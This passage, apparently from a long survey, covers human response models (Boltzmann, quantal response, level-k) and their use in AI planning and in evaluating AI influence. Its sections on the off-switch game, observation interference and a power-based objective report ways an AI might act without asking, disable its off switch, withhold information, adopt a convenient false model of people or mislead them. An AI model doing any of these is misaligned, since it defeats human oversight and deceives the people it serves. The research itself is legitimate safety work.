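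Planning for a trusting person can also benefit that person. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, where the person learns from the robot's pushes how heavily the robot's objective penalizes effort. The robot that planned for a trusting person began by pulling the table the wrong way, which persuaded the person to take over. Both had lower total costs than when the robot was conservative or optimistic.

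The result depended on the simulated person learning in the way the robot's model assumed. When the person never updated, or expected the robot to keep doing whatever it was doing, the pulling was wasted effort and the other two robots could do better. A robot whose model assumed a fast learner lost less from this mistake, because the model predicted that a short pull would be enough.

Losey and Sadigh then tested two robots with ten volunteers aged 18 to 29, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Each person did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that unbalanced the pole at the start, and half of them began with the unbalancing robot. With that robot, people spent a larger share of the time controlling the cart (p < 0.001), and the pole stayed up for less of the time (p < 0.05). On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted to keep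 the pole upright was 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the unbalancing one. Yet people felt they understood the two robots about equally well, at 5.45 and 5.05.

Both robots had the goal of an upright pole, so people's beliefs about the second one were wrong. But the study is weak evidence that those beliefs caused the extra effort, because a pole that keeps getting knocked over takes more work whatever people believe about the robot. The robot also followed a fixed rule inspired by the trusting model rather than computing a plan from it.

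### Whether to let the person decide

The robot with the plates had its own costs to avoid. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an AI that wants only what the person wants but is unsure what that is. The AI has an action in mind that is worth U to the person, who knows U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the AI off. The three choices are worth

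act: E[U]  switch off: 0  wait: E[P(person allows | U) × U]

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with negative values replaced by zero. This is at least as much as either alternative is worth, and strictly more if the AI thinks U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. But an AI that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and loses by it if the person might make a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

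For a noisy person they use the Boltzmann rule, P(person allows | U) = σ(βU). (Their own β runs the other way, with zero for perfect rationality.) To see how much depends on it, suppose the AI thinks its action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. These figures are invented. Acting at once is worth 0.8. If p = σ(2β) is the chance that the person decides correctly, waiting is worth

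0.7 × 2p − 0.3 × 2(1 − p) = 2p − 0.6

This exceeds 0.8 when p is above 0.7, which means β above ½ ln(7/3), or about 0.42.

| β the AI assumes | Chance the person is right | Value of waiting | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Acts |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Acts |
| 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Either |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.16 | Waits |
| Perfect rationality | 1 | 1.40 | Waits |

The AI's best guess is right 70 per cent of the time, so it waits only for a person who is right more often than that. If the AI were 95 per cent sure of its action, the person would need a β of about 1.47 for it to wait.

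The person loses whether the AI underestimates or overestimates β. If the person's β is 1 and the AI thinks it is 0.2, the AI acts without asking, and the person loses 0.36 on average and has no say in the decision. If the person's β is 0.2 and the AI thinks it is 1, the AI waits for the person to decide, and the person loses 0.20. Underestimating β is also harder to discover, because an AI that never waits never sees what the person would have decided.

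Higher stakes make the AI more willing to wait. If the action were worth +10 or −10 with the same probabilities, a β of about 0.085 would be enough for the AI to wait. This assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is doubtful for decisions made in a hurry.

If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², there is a general formula:

advantage of waiting = s² × average slope − |μ| × P(person overrules the AI's best guess)

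The slope is how fast the chance of permission rises with U. For a Boltzmann person it equals βp(1 − p), where p is now the chance of permission at a given U. The same expression determined how far a small discount moved the commuter. A person's responsiveness to value therefore lets an AI steer them with discounts and also gives it a reason to let them decide.

A designer could make an AI wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. An AI with another source might disable the switch, use that source to learn about U, and then decide for itself.

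Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both the normal distribution and the Boltzmann rule in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They give the person one probability of deciding correctly when the action is good and another when it is bad. The value of waiting is the expected gain from the good actions the person allows, minus the expected loss from the bad ones they allow. In the invented case, waiting is worth 0.81, barely more than acting, if the person blocks 40 per cent of good actions and allows 5 per cent of bad ones. It is worth 1.09 if they block 5 per cent of good actions and allow 40 per cent of bad ones. When the stakes are equal, the Boltzmann rule gives both kinds of mistake the same probability, so no value of β could describe either person.

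This treatment models a person who errs as a rational player with the opposite goals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that counterintuitive and object that the AI never learns anything about the person. In their version, the person first sends the AI a record of past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they preferred. The AI estimates the person's tastes from it, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The person's choices contain normally distributed noise.

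The results agree with the original ones. If the person is rational, an AI that is at all uncertain about their tastes always does best to defer. An AI with no uncertainty never does best to defer to someone whose choices are noisy. When the AI is uncertain and the person is noisy, whether the AI should defer depends on the amount of uncertainty and noise. Benavoli and colleagues also add a small penalty for each message. An AI that is certain of the person's tastes then acts without asking even a perfectly rational person, because asking incurs the penalty and can't change what the AI does.

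Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI received 30 noisy comparisons and estimated the person's tastes in one of four ways. With each of the three methods that tracked how uncertain the estimate was, the AI sometimes deferred. With the fourth, which kept only the most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, the AI never deferred. They conclude that AI systems should represent their uncertainty. However, their AI knows exactly how noisy the person is, so the simulations don't cover an AI that represents its uncertainty about tastes but has the wrong β.

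### Hiding information from a noisy chooser

An AI that shares a person's goals may also have a reason to limit what that person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person more information. The paper avoids the word "deception" because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate, though less precise, beliefs.

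In their example, someone has to run a command with one of two flags and does not know which is better. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which names the better flag but not its value. A rational person picks the better flag either way and gets 4 on average, so the missing detail makes no difference.

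A Boltzmann person with β = 1 does better with the summary than with the full page. With the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4 and the person chooses it 98 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the full page, the person nearly always takes the better flag when it is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, so the average payoff is 3.86. An AI that maximises this person's average payoff therefore withholds the page. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β above zero there is some game in which the AI's best policy interferes in this way, even though neither side has private information.

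In the same example, the full page is better than the summary if β is low enough. At β = 0.2, the full page gives an average payoff of 3.08 and the summary only 2.76. This person makes many mistakes, but the full page makes them rarer when 7 units are at stake. The two give equal average payoffs at a β of about 0.77. So an AI that assumes β = 1 would hide information from this person and lower their average payoff by 0.32. An evaluator who counted only how often the person picked the better flag would miss the harm, because the summary raises that rate slightly, from 68 to 69 per cent.

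The length of the page does not enter the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread. The mistakes come entirely from the Boltzmann rule's assumption that people choose carelessly when they know that little is at stake. If people do this because care isn't worth the trouble, the effort of choosing more carefully with the summary may offset part of the 0.07 it gains them.

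An AI can have two other reasons to interfere, even when the person's choices are not noisy. If it knows which versions of a program will work on someone's computer but can't tell that person, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list. If it wants to learn what someone prefers, it can change the options they appear to have and watch what they choose. This second reason disappears if the person chooses with the AI's need for information in mind, or if the two can talk. An AI's model of the person therefore has to cover how people explain themselves as well as how they choose.

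### Retained power, step by step

The AI in these games tries to give people what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025, revised 2026) instead propose an AI that tries to keep people able to get whatever they might come to want. Its objective is their measure of retained power. The calculation starts with a list of possible goals, each a set of world states in which the person would have what they wanted.

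The AI first computes how well the person can attain each goal g. This capability, C(g), is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. The AI computes this expectation from its own policy and a response model, which predicts how the person would act if g were their goal. Without discounting, C(g) is the probability that the person eventually reaches g.

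The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, which is why certain outcomes count for more than coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With k possible outcomes, power then runs from log₂ k down to −log₂ k, the value when each outcome happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does. The person pressing one of four buttons at random, who had 0 bits when ζ was 1, has −2 bits on this scale.

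The next step combines everyone's power at a given moment:

P = −log₂ Σ_people 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with the least power. At ξ = 1, if one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain in power for one other person who started with the same amount of power can make up for it. The response model also affects whom the AI prioritises, because people it models as noisy have less computed power and therefore get more weight.

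Finally, the AI combines P over future moments and over the ways events could turn out, again giving extra weight to bad cases. It then chooses its actions by a Boltzmann rule of its own. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to maximise the measure completely, because the measure or the model behind it may be wrong. They derive most of these formulas from axioms, such as the requirement that a person's powers in two unrelated situations add up.

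Their comparison with information-theoretic empowerment, the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to outcomes, depends on how that person chooses. Take a single choice with ζ = 1, where each possible outcome is one goal. A rational person picks the action most likely to produce the outcome they want, so their retained power is

log₂ Z, where Z = Σ_s max_a P(s | a)

Empowerment cannot exceed log₂ Z bits. The proof uses a reference distribution that gives each outcome s the probability max_a P(s | a) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. Learning which action the person took therefore provides at most log₂ Z bits about the outcome, whatever probability the person gives each action.

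The maximum over actions in Z is there only because the person is rational. A person who chooses noisily sometimes takes a worse action, which lowers retained power but not empowerment. In the four-button example, someone who presses the right button 71 per cent of the time (β = 2) has 1.5 bits of retained power and 2 bits of empowerment.

When the buttons are unreliable, a person's retained power can exceed their empowerment even if they sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose there are two buttons and each produces its own outcome 90 per cent of the time. Empowerment is then 0.53 bits, and a rational person's retained power is 0.85 bits. Retained power falls below empowerment only when β drops below about 1.57, at which point the person presses the right button 78 per cent of the time.

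### How many options to offer

An AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. One that maximised retained power would stop at some point, because a noisy person gets lost in a long menu. Suppose each of k options fulfils a different goal, so that the option the person wants is worth 1 to them and the rest are worth 0. A Boltzmann person picks the right one with probability

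p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Ignoring discounting, the person's power is log₂(k × p^ζ). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1)

and therefore k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), rounded to a whole number.

With ζ = 2 and β = 3, the best menu has 19 options. The person gets what they want 53 per cent of the time, and the AI computes their power as log₂(19 × 0.53²), or about +2.4 bits. If the person's β is really 1, the best menu has two options. Offered 19, they find the right one 13 per cent of the time, and their power is about −1.6 bits. Power can be negative here because the goals are only the final outcomes. Heitzig and Potham normally require the goals to cover every state, which rules out negative power.

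| Person's real β | Power with 2 options, best if β = 1 | Power with 19 options, best if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 bits | −1.6 bits |
| 3 | +0.9 bits | +2.4 bits |

Overestimating β costs the person 1.7 bits and underestimating it costs 1.5, so in this example caution is not much safer than optimism.

The form of the response model matters as much as β. Under the Boltzmann rule, every extra option is another one the person might pick by mistake, the same property that made three copies of a bus so attractive. But people may narrow a menu down in stages. Suppose the AI sorts 20 options into four groups of five, and a person with β = 3 chooses first a group and then an option. They succeed 73 per cent of the time instead of 51, and their power rises from 2.4 to 3.4 bits. An AI that assumed the person chose among all 20 options at once would calculate no benefit from sorting them.

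The assumed error rate also affects whether the AI obeys an instruction at once. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders one of two tasks, and the AI can require confirmations before it starts. With their 2026 formula and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the AI asks for no confirmation if the person errs 1 per cent of the time, one if they err 10 per cent of the time, and two if they err 30 per cent of the time. The number falls as the error rate approaches 50 per cent, because people then often fail to confirm an order they meant.

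The AI's prediction about the person even determines whether the AI can be paused. In one calculation, the AI's help raises someone's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the AI controls whether its pause button works. It keeps the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about 1 time in 11. The calculation assumes the person has a fixed chance of pressing the button, whether or not a pause would be a good idea. In the off-switch game, an AI has no reason to wait for such a person. In this calculation, the AI keeps the button working only because being able to pause the AI counts as an extra goal the person can reach.

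### Raising β, or the estimate of it

The 2025 version of the measure assumed a person who acts partly out of habit and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule. The 2026 version accepts any response model and keeps this one as an example. In both, β may vary with the situation, and Heitzig and Potham note that this gives the AI an incentive to bring about situations in which β is higher. The incentive can be large. In the menu example, increasing a person's β from 1 to 3 raises the power the AI can give them from 0.1 to 2.4 bits.

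An AI could reduce people's mistakes by explaining the options better or giving them more time. It could also keep people away from unfamiliar or difficult decisions, where they make more mistakes. The list of goals provides some protection against this only if it includes goals that need difficult decisions, because power then falls when those goals become unreachable.

Knowing β is not always enough to predict what the person will do. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which someone earns 1 unit per period until they make a wrong choice, which ends the income for good. How much today's choice matters to this person depends on how likely they think they are to slip later. With β = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the equations hold if the person makes the right choice 63 per cent, 93 per cent or practically 100 per cent of the time. In the 63 per cent case, the person expects to slip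 soon and so has little reason to be careful now. The 2026 version avoids the problem by considering only situations that never return to an earlier state.

There is little evidence yet on how such an AI would behave. The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in which a robot shared a small grid world with a simulated person without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way. Its model of the person was correct by construction.

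Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a model of the world that is "convenient" but inaccurate, particularly in the parameters that describe human behaviour, including β. An AI that has given 19 options to someone whose β is 1 can reach +2.4 bits by coming to believe that β is 3, even though nothing has changed for the person. They also expect that the AI might mislead people about one another when accurate expectations would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its own model predicts. That would discourage lies about other people, but if the model were wrong, it would also encourage the AI to spread its mistakes.

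## Which models predict people

Most of the evidence on which response model predicts people comes from simple games played for small sums of money. In one kind of test, researchers fit each model to some of the players' choices and check how well it predicts other choices. In the other, they compute a strategy against each model, play it against people and measure the payoffs. The second test is closer to what an AI does when it plans around a person.

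### Five models, ten experiments

In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit form of quantal response equilibrium to data from several existing experiments, and Camerer, Ho and Chong later fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to many games. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that such studies usually compared a model only with Nash equilibrium or with variants of itself. Most also tested a model on the same data used to set its parameters, which a flexible model can fit well even if it predicts new data poorly.

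Their own comparison pools ten experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest, repeating this until every game was used for testing. A model's score was the probability it gave to the choices people made. They compared quantal response equilibrium, level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k, and noisy introspection, in which each further step of reasoning is noisier than the last.

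In 82 per cent of the games, at least one player took an action that no Nash equilibrium allows, so the unmodified theory gives the data a probability of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance of random error. Even with this change, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than each of the five other models in eight of the ten experiments. In one of the two exceptions, the players were finance and accounting students near the end of their degrees.

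Neither noise nor limited depth was clearly the better predictor. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection beat the two pure depth models on five datasets and lost to them on five others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which has both features, did best overall. This suggests that people choose noisily and reason only a few steps ahead. An evaluator who leaves out either feature can badly mismeasure AI influence, as the commuter and recommendation game examples showed.

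The winning model's best-fitting parameters, however, did not make sense as descriptions of how people think, so Wright and Leyton-Brown built a simpler model, quantal cognitive hierarchy, which predicted better with fewer parameters. A model can evidently predict choices well without describing the reasoning behind them, which is a reason for caution in relying on one when an AI does something unlike anything in the data.

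### How many steps people take

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in which a player's choice shows how many steps of reasoning the player has taken. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a large bonus. As Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Arad and Rubinstein treat asking for 20 as level 0, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

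In the money game, the level-1 choice barely depends on assumptions about level 0. If level-0 players picked at random among the ten amounts, 19 would still be the best reply as long as the bonus was more than 10 shekels. But in the recommendation game, the level-1 person's choice depended entirely on whether the level-0 AI was honest. Analyzing the money game still requires a model of noise, because a player who asks for 17 may have reasoned three steps or just picked a number.

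Estimates of the average depth of reasoning vary a good deal. Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended an average of 1.5 steps for the cognitive hierarchy model. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the same parameter from their pooled data and found a 99 per cent interval of 0.51 to 0.59. An average of 0.55 implies that 58 per cent of players take no steps of reasoning, compared with 22 per cent at an average of 1.5.

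This changes the influence score in the recommendation game. As before, suppose that everyone takes the option they think best, and that level 0 is either honest and credulous or random:

| Assumed level 0 | Following rate, average depth 1.5 | Following rate, average depth 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and credulous | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Everyone follows in the top right cell because, at a depth of 0.55, even people who reason many steps believe that honest AIs outnumber slanting ones. These results are calculations for the invented game. Both estimates of depth come from models with a random level 0, so in the top row they are used outside the setting in which they were estimated.

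In the 2016 study, Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced the random level-0 player with one who follows simple rules. This player favours actions with the best possible outcome, the best worst case or the most equal split, and actions that would give high payoffs if both players chose them. All three models they tried predicted better with this player, and the two weaker models improved most. When the level-0 player also responded to how large the best and worst payoffs were, the estimated share of level-0 players rose from 37 to 65 per cent. Much of the behaviour that looked like strategic reasoning when level-0 players were assumed to act randomly could therefore come from simple rules that ignore the other player's incentives.

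Direct evidence about level 0 is mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe an experiment by Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman, who used a random time limit to make people choose quickly and then let them revise. The quick choices did not differ significantly from random ones. Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other written arguments for a choice. They found starting points that were clearly not random, and the more sophisticated players' descriptions of naive play were close to how naive players actually played.

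### Ninety thousand choices

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment on the simplest games, in which two players each have two options. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, they collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 such games from 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 games, each against a different stranger, and saw no results until the end.

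A model's "completeness" score is 0 per cent if it predicts only as well as random guessing, and 100 per cent if it predicts as well as a neural network trained to predict choices directly from the payoff table. All the scores come from games that were not used for fitting.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Noisy level-1 | 77.5% |
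| Noisy level-1 with risk aversion | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
| Noisy level-2 with the same additions | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with noise and beliefs about noise varying by game | 96% |
| The same, with depth varying too | 97% |

The figure for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy because it measures only the correlation between predictions and choices. The average squared error of Nash equilibrium was nearly twice that of random guessing, since it often predicts with certainty a choice that many people do not make.

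In these games, noise matters much more than depth of reasoning. Quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs are correct, predicts choices about as well as a model in which people think one step ahead. Depth may matter more for AI influence, because Zhu and colleagues left out games with no equilibrium in fixed choices, such as the choice between Calais and Normandy, where one more step of reasoning can reverse the best move. Their players also sent no messages, so nobody had to decide whether to take one at face value.

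The jump from 86 to 96 per cent comes from letting the noise vary with the game. Zhu and colleagues kept the level-2 model but had a small neural network set its noise parameters from the payoff table. Variation in the noise in people's responses to their own beliefs mattered more than variation in how noisy they thought others were. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point.

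To find out what makes a game hard, they looked for features of the payoffs that went with noisier choices. People chose more noisily when their payoffs varied more, when finding the equilibrium took more steps, and when each option was better against a different move by the opponent. They chose less noisily when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. Together the features explained about a third of the differences in noise between games. People also took slightly longer over the games that these features marked as complex and, in a follow-up experiment, felt slightly less sure of their choices. (The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.24.)

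In one of these results, people responded less sharply to each point in games with a larger maximum payoff, other things equal. If β falls as payoffs grow, people are less careful at higher stakes than the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β predicts. But the largest possible payoff was 50 cents, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a lot is at stake.

An evaluator who measures β on an easy decision will probably overestimate it for a hard one. This error can make the influence score too high or too low, depending on the kind of influence, as in the examples of the prosecutor's scheme and the small discount on the bus.

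### Guards and gates

The most direct comparison of perfect and noisy rationality comes from research on airport security. Software already in use at Los Angeles airport assigned guards at random, with probabilities computed for a perfectly rational attacker. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), an extended version of a 2011 conference paper, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested that assumption on people. Three guards defended eight gates, and participants chose one gate to attack. For each gate they saw the reward for getting through, the penalty for being caught and the probability of a guard.

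The computer's guard probabilities represent the AI's action, and the participant's choice of gate is the response. Participants saw the probabilities, so they did not have to guess how the defender reasoned, and Yang and colleagues note that level-k reasoning therefore doesn't apply. The experiment tests how people choose but not how they form beliefs.

Yang and colleagues computed one plan of guard probabilities for a perfectly rational attacker and others for a logit attacker. One logit plan used λ = 0.76, which they had estimated from earlier participants. They tested the plans in seven games with different payoffs, ranging from −11 to +10, and recruited at least 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each combination of game and plan. Based on the participants' published choices, the defender averages −1.23 points per attack across the seven games with the rational-attacker plan and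 −0.14 with the logit plan. The logit plan did better in every game, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

The rational-attacker plan failed in the first game because it made all eight gates worth almost the same to the attacker, between 1.60 and 1.71 points, and relied on the attacker to settle this near-tie in the defender's favour. That meant choosing gate 6, which would earn the defender 2.67 points. Only 23 per cent of participants chose it, while 36 per cent chose gate 8, which was guarded just 7 per cent of the time and lost the defender 4.02 points on average. The defender's actual result was −1.59. The prosecutor's original scheme had the same weakness, since it left the judge only just willing to convict.

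For the logit plan in the same game, the logit model predicts a payoff of 0.22, and the defender got 0.21. The agreement is partly luck, because two of the model's errors cancelled out. It predicted 40 per cent of attackers at gate 4 and 18 per cent at gate 6, but the real figures were 30 and 33 per cent.

The logit plan did better in every game than a plan that guarded against the worst possible attack, so caution alone does not explain its success. It also beat plans based on prospect theory in every game. Prospect theory assumes that people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains, but still always pick the option that seems best to them. In this setting, allowing for noise in people's choices helped more than correcting for how they value risks.

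The logit model predicted individual choices no better than the rational model did. Both models predict the same gate as the most likely target, and 67 per cent of attackers chose a different one. The logit model was better at predicting the share of attackers who chose each gate. By one measure, the distance between predicted and actual shares was about 0.22 for the logit model and 0.76 for the rational model. An influence score is a difference between probabilities, so its accuracy depends more on predicting shares correctly than on predicting one person's choice.

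### A rival that does without a model

A later method called MATCH beat the logit plan in tests on more than 100 games. It limits the defender's loss from any mistake by the attacker, in proportion to the attacker's own loss, without predicting which mistakes the attacker will make. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, asked whether modelling people was still worthwhile.

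They kept the logit choice rule but changed what it takes people to value. Expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability. Their version simply adds up what participants see on the screen:

value of a gate = −9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

Here the penalty is a negative number. With these weights, raising the probability of a guard by ten percentage points deters people as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games, then tested both models on 100 other games. People's choices were statistically compatible with the ordinary logit model in 8 per cent of those games and with the new model in 51 per cent.

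Plans based on the new model beat MATCH by a statistically significant margin in 13 of 22 games and lost in one. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same values and tuned its level of caution, those plans won only five games and lost three. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better account of what people care about, which helped both methods.

Twenty-seven current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit also played the game. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 instead of 0.77. If one of two gates were a point better, the experts would pick it 71 per cent of the time and the online workers 68 per cent. Against the experts, the new plan beat the rational-attacker plan in all 22 games, 19 times with statistical significance. So perfect rationality was a poor assumption even for people trained in this kind of work. The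 new plan's lead over MATCH was smaller, with six significant wins and three losses.

### Noise that can explain anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, without restrictions on the noise, can fit any pattern of choices in a single game. Suppose the train is worth 1 unit more than the bus to the commuter, who still takes the bus 90 per cent of the time. Noise that adds 2 units to the bus nine times in ten and subtracts 18 units the tenth time fits this behaviour, because it averages zero and puts the bus ahead 90 per cent of the time. An evaluator who could choose new noise for every action by the AI could justify any influence score from −1 to 1.

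One reply is to restrict the noise. The regular form of quantal response equilibrium, from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the 90 per cent but still allows the bus any share up to half.

A stronger reply is to fix the form of the noise and its parameter in advance, then predict new games. Zhu and colleagues used a single noise parameter for all their games, and quantal response equilibrium still reached 76.5 per cent completeness on games outside the fitting data. With λ fixed at 0.76, however, the logit model was incompatible with the choices in 92 of the 100 security games, so in this form it can't fit everything.

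Letting a neural network set the noise for each game brings back some of the freedom that Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected to. To address this, Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 1,008 new people played 500 new games. Without refitting, their most flexible model explained 91 per cent of the variation in choices between games, compared with 81 per cent for the best model with fixed parameters. The flexible model had therefore learned something about people that carried over to new games, although the same procedure had generated both sets of games.

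### Using old parameters in a new game

Parameters transfer less well to a different kind of game. Nguyen and colleagues tripled the size of the security game to 24 gates and nine guards. With the weights from the smaller game, their plan beat MATCH significantly in eight of 22 games and lost in three. After they re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, it won eleven and lost one.

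The new weights suggest that the model failed to transfer because people responded more sharply to both protection and reward in the larger game. Both weights were about 50% larger, but people traded the two off much as before, with ten percentage points of extra protection offsetting 2.9 points of reward, compared with 2.7 earlier. If this held more widely, an evaluator could reuse what is known about people's trade-offs but would need new data on how consistently they act on them. For the experts, however, the same extra protection offset 2.0 points of reward, so trade-offs differ between groups of people.

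The effect of a wrong parameter depends on the decision. Yang and colleagues also tried λ = 0.55, estimated from a pilot study, and the resulting plan did about as well as the one for λ = 0.76. Guard probabilities can shift gradually as λ changes, but the AI in the off-switch game goes from acting to waiting at a single value of β, so even a small error near that value can change what it does.

People can behave differently even in games with the same strategic structure. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden compared a game in which players try to match each other, one in which they try to differ, and hide and seek. In each game, every option is strategically equivalent to every other. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that no single level-0 rule and mix of levels could explain the results of all three games. People may start from whichever option stands out, or reason to different depths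 in different games. An AI assistant often controls the wording and layout that make an option stand out, so it may be able to change where a person's reasoning starts.

AI researchers sometimes adopt a model of human behavior whose evidence comes from a different setting. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) uses quantal level-k to simulate people crossing a room, citing the model's success in one-shot games, and sets β to 1. The simulated people move step by step and can react to each other's movements, which players in one-shot games cannot do.

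### From strangers to assistants

A person who gets an unfamiliar recommendation from a new assistant is somewhat like a player in these experiments, because they have no record of the assistant's advice and must decide from what they can see. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year can draw on what they have learned from its past advice. Zhu and colleagues deliberately prevented learning by changing opponents and withholding results, and Wright and Leyton-Brown left models of learning out of their comparison. A depth of 0.55 or a λ of 0.77 is therefore a poor guide to what a long-term user will do.

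The experiments also gave participants information that users of AI lack. Players in the matrix games saw everyone's payoffs, and attackers in the security game saw the probability of a guard at each gate. A user may not know that an assistant earns a commission, let alone how often it slants its advice. Users' errors in belief are therefore likely to be larger, and these experiments provide little evidence about them. None of the main comparisons includes a message that someone could believe or doubt, so they can't show which of the prosecutor's judges is most like a real person.

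People do not switch all at once when one option becomes slightly better than another. This held for students, online workers and intelligence experts, and it is the finding most likely to carry over to AI assistants. An evaluator who assumes perfect rationality will therefore probably misjudge an AI whose influence depends on people acting on very small advantages. The security game does not show how large the error would be for a particular assistant, because the computer in the game used the same plan against everyone, while an assistant can adapt to one user.

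An AI's manner might also change how carefully people choose. In *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (Roth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a talking robot encouraged one player of the security game and discouraged another. The discouraged player chose more rationally, judging by the λ estimated for each, but with only two players, the difference may have had nothing to do with the robot.

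## Why rationality is hard to infer from behaviour

Suppose a commuter values the train 1 unit more than the bus and takes it 73 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would behave this way. So would a commuter who picks at random on 54 per cent of days and makes the best choice on the rest, since half of the random picks land on the train. The record of choices fits both models equally well, but they give different influence scores when an AI improves the bus:

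| Bus's lead over the train, before and after | Influence if Boltzmann, β = 1 | Influence if random 54% of the time and otherwise perfect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| −1 to +5 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

Under the second model, the small improvement has no effect because the train is still better on the days when the commuter chooses carefully. The large improvement changes the commuter's choice on all of those days but has no effect on the days when the commuter chooses at random, so influence cannot rise above 0.46.

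Testing a choice with a different gap would separate the models, but more records of the same choice would not. If the train's lead rose to 2 units, the Boltzmann commuter would take the train 88 per cent of the time, while the other would still take it 73 per cent of the time. But some ambiguity remains even when a researcher knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

### Opposite goals, same choices

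Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Researchers see only the actions, and many combinations of wants and biases produce the same ones. A commuter who always takes the train may prefer it and be good at getting what he wants. He may instead prefer the bus and be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he may have no preference and take the train by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer would not show which is correct.

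Scientists often settle such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If an explanation reproduces all of a person's behaviour, its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that generates that behaviour. The reflex account adds almost nothing to that minimum. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the theory that people want the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible theory.

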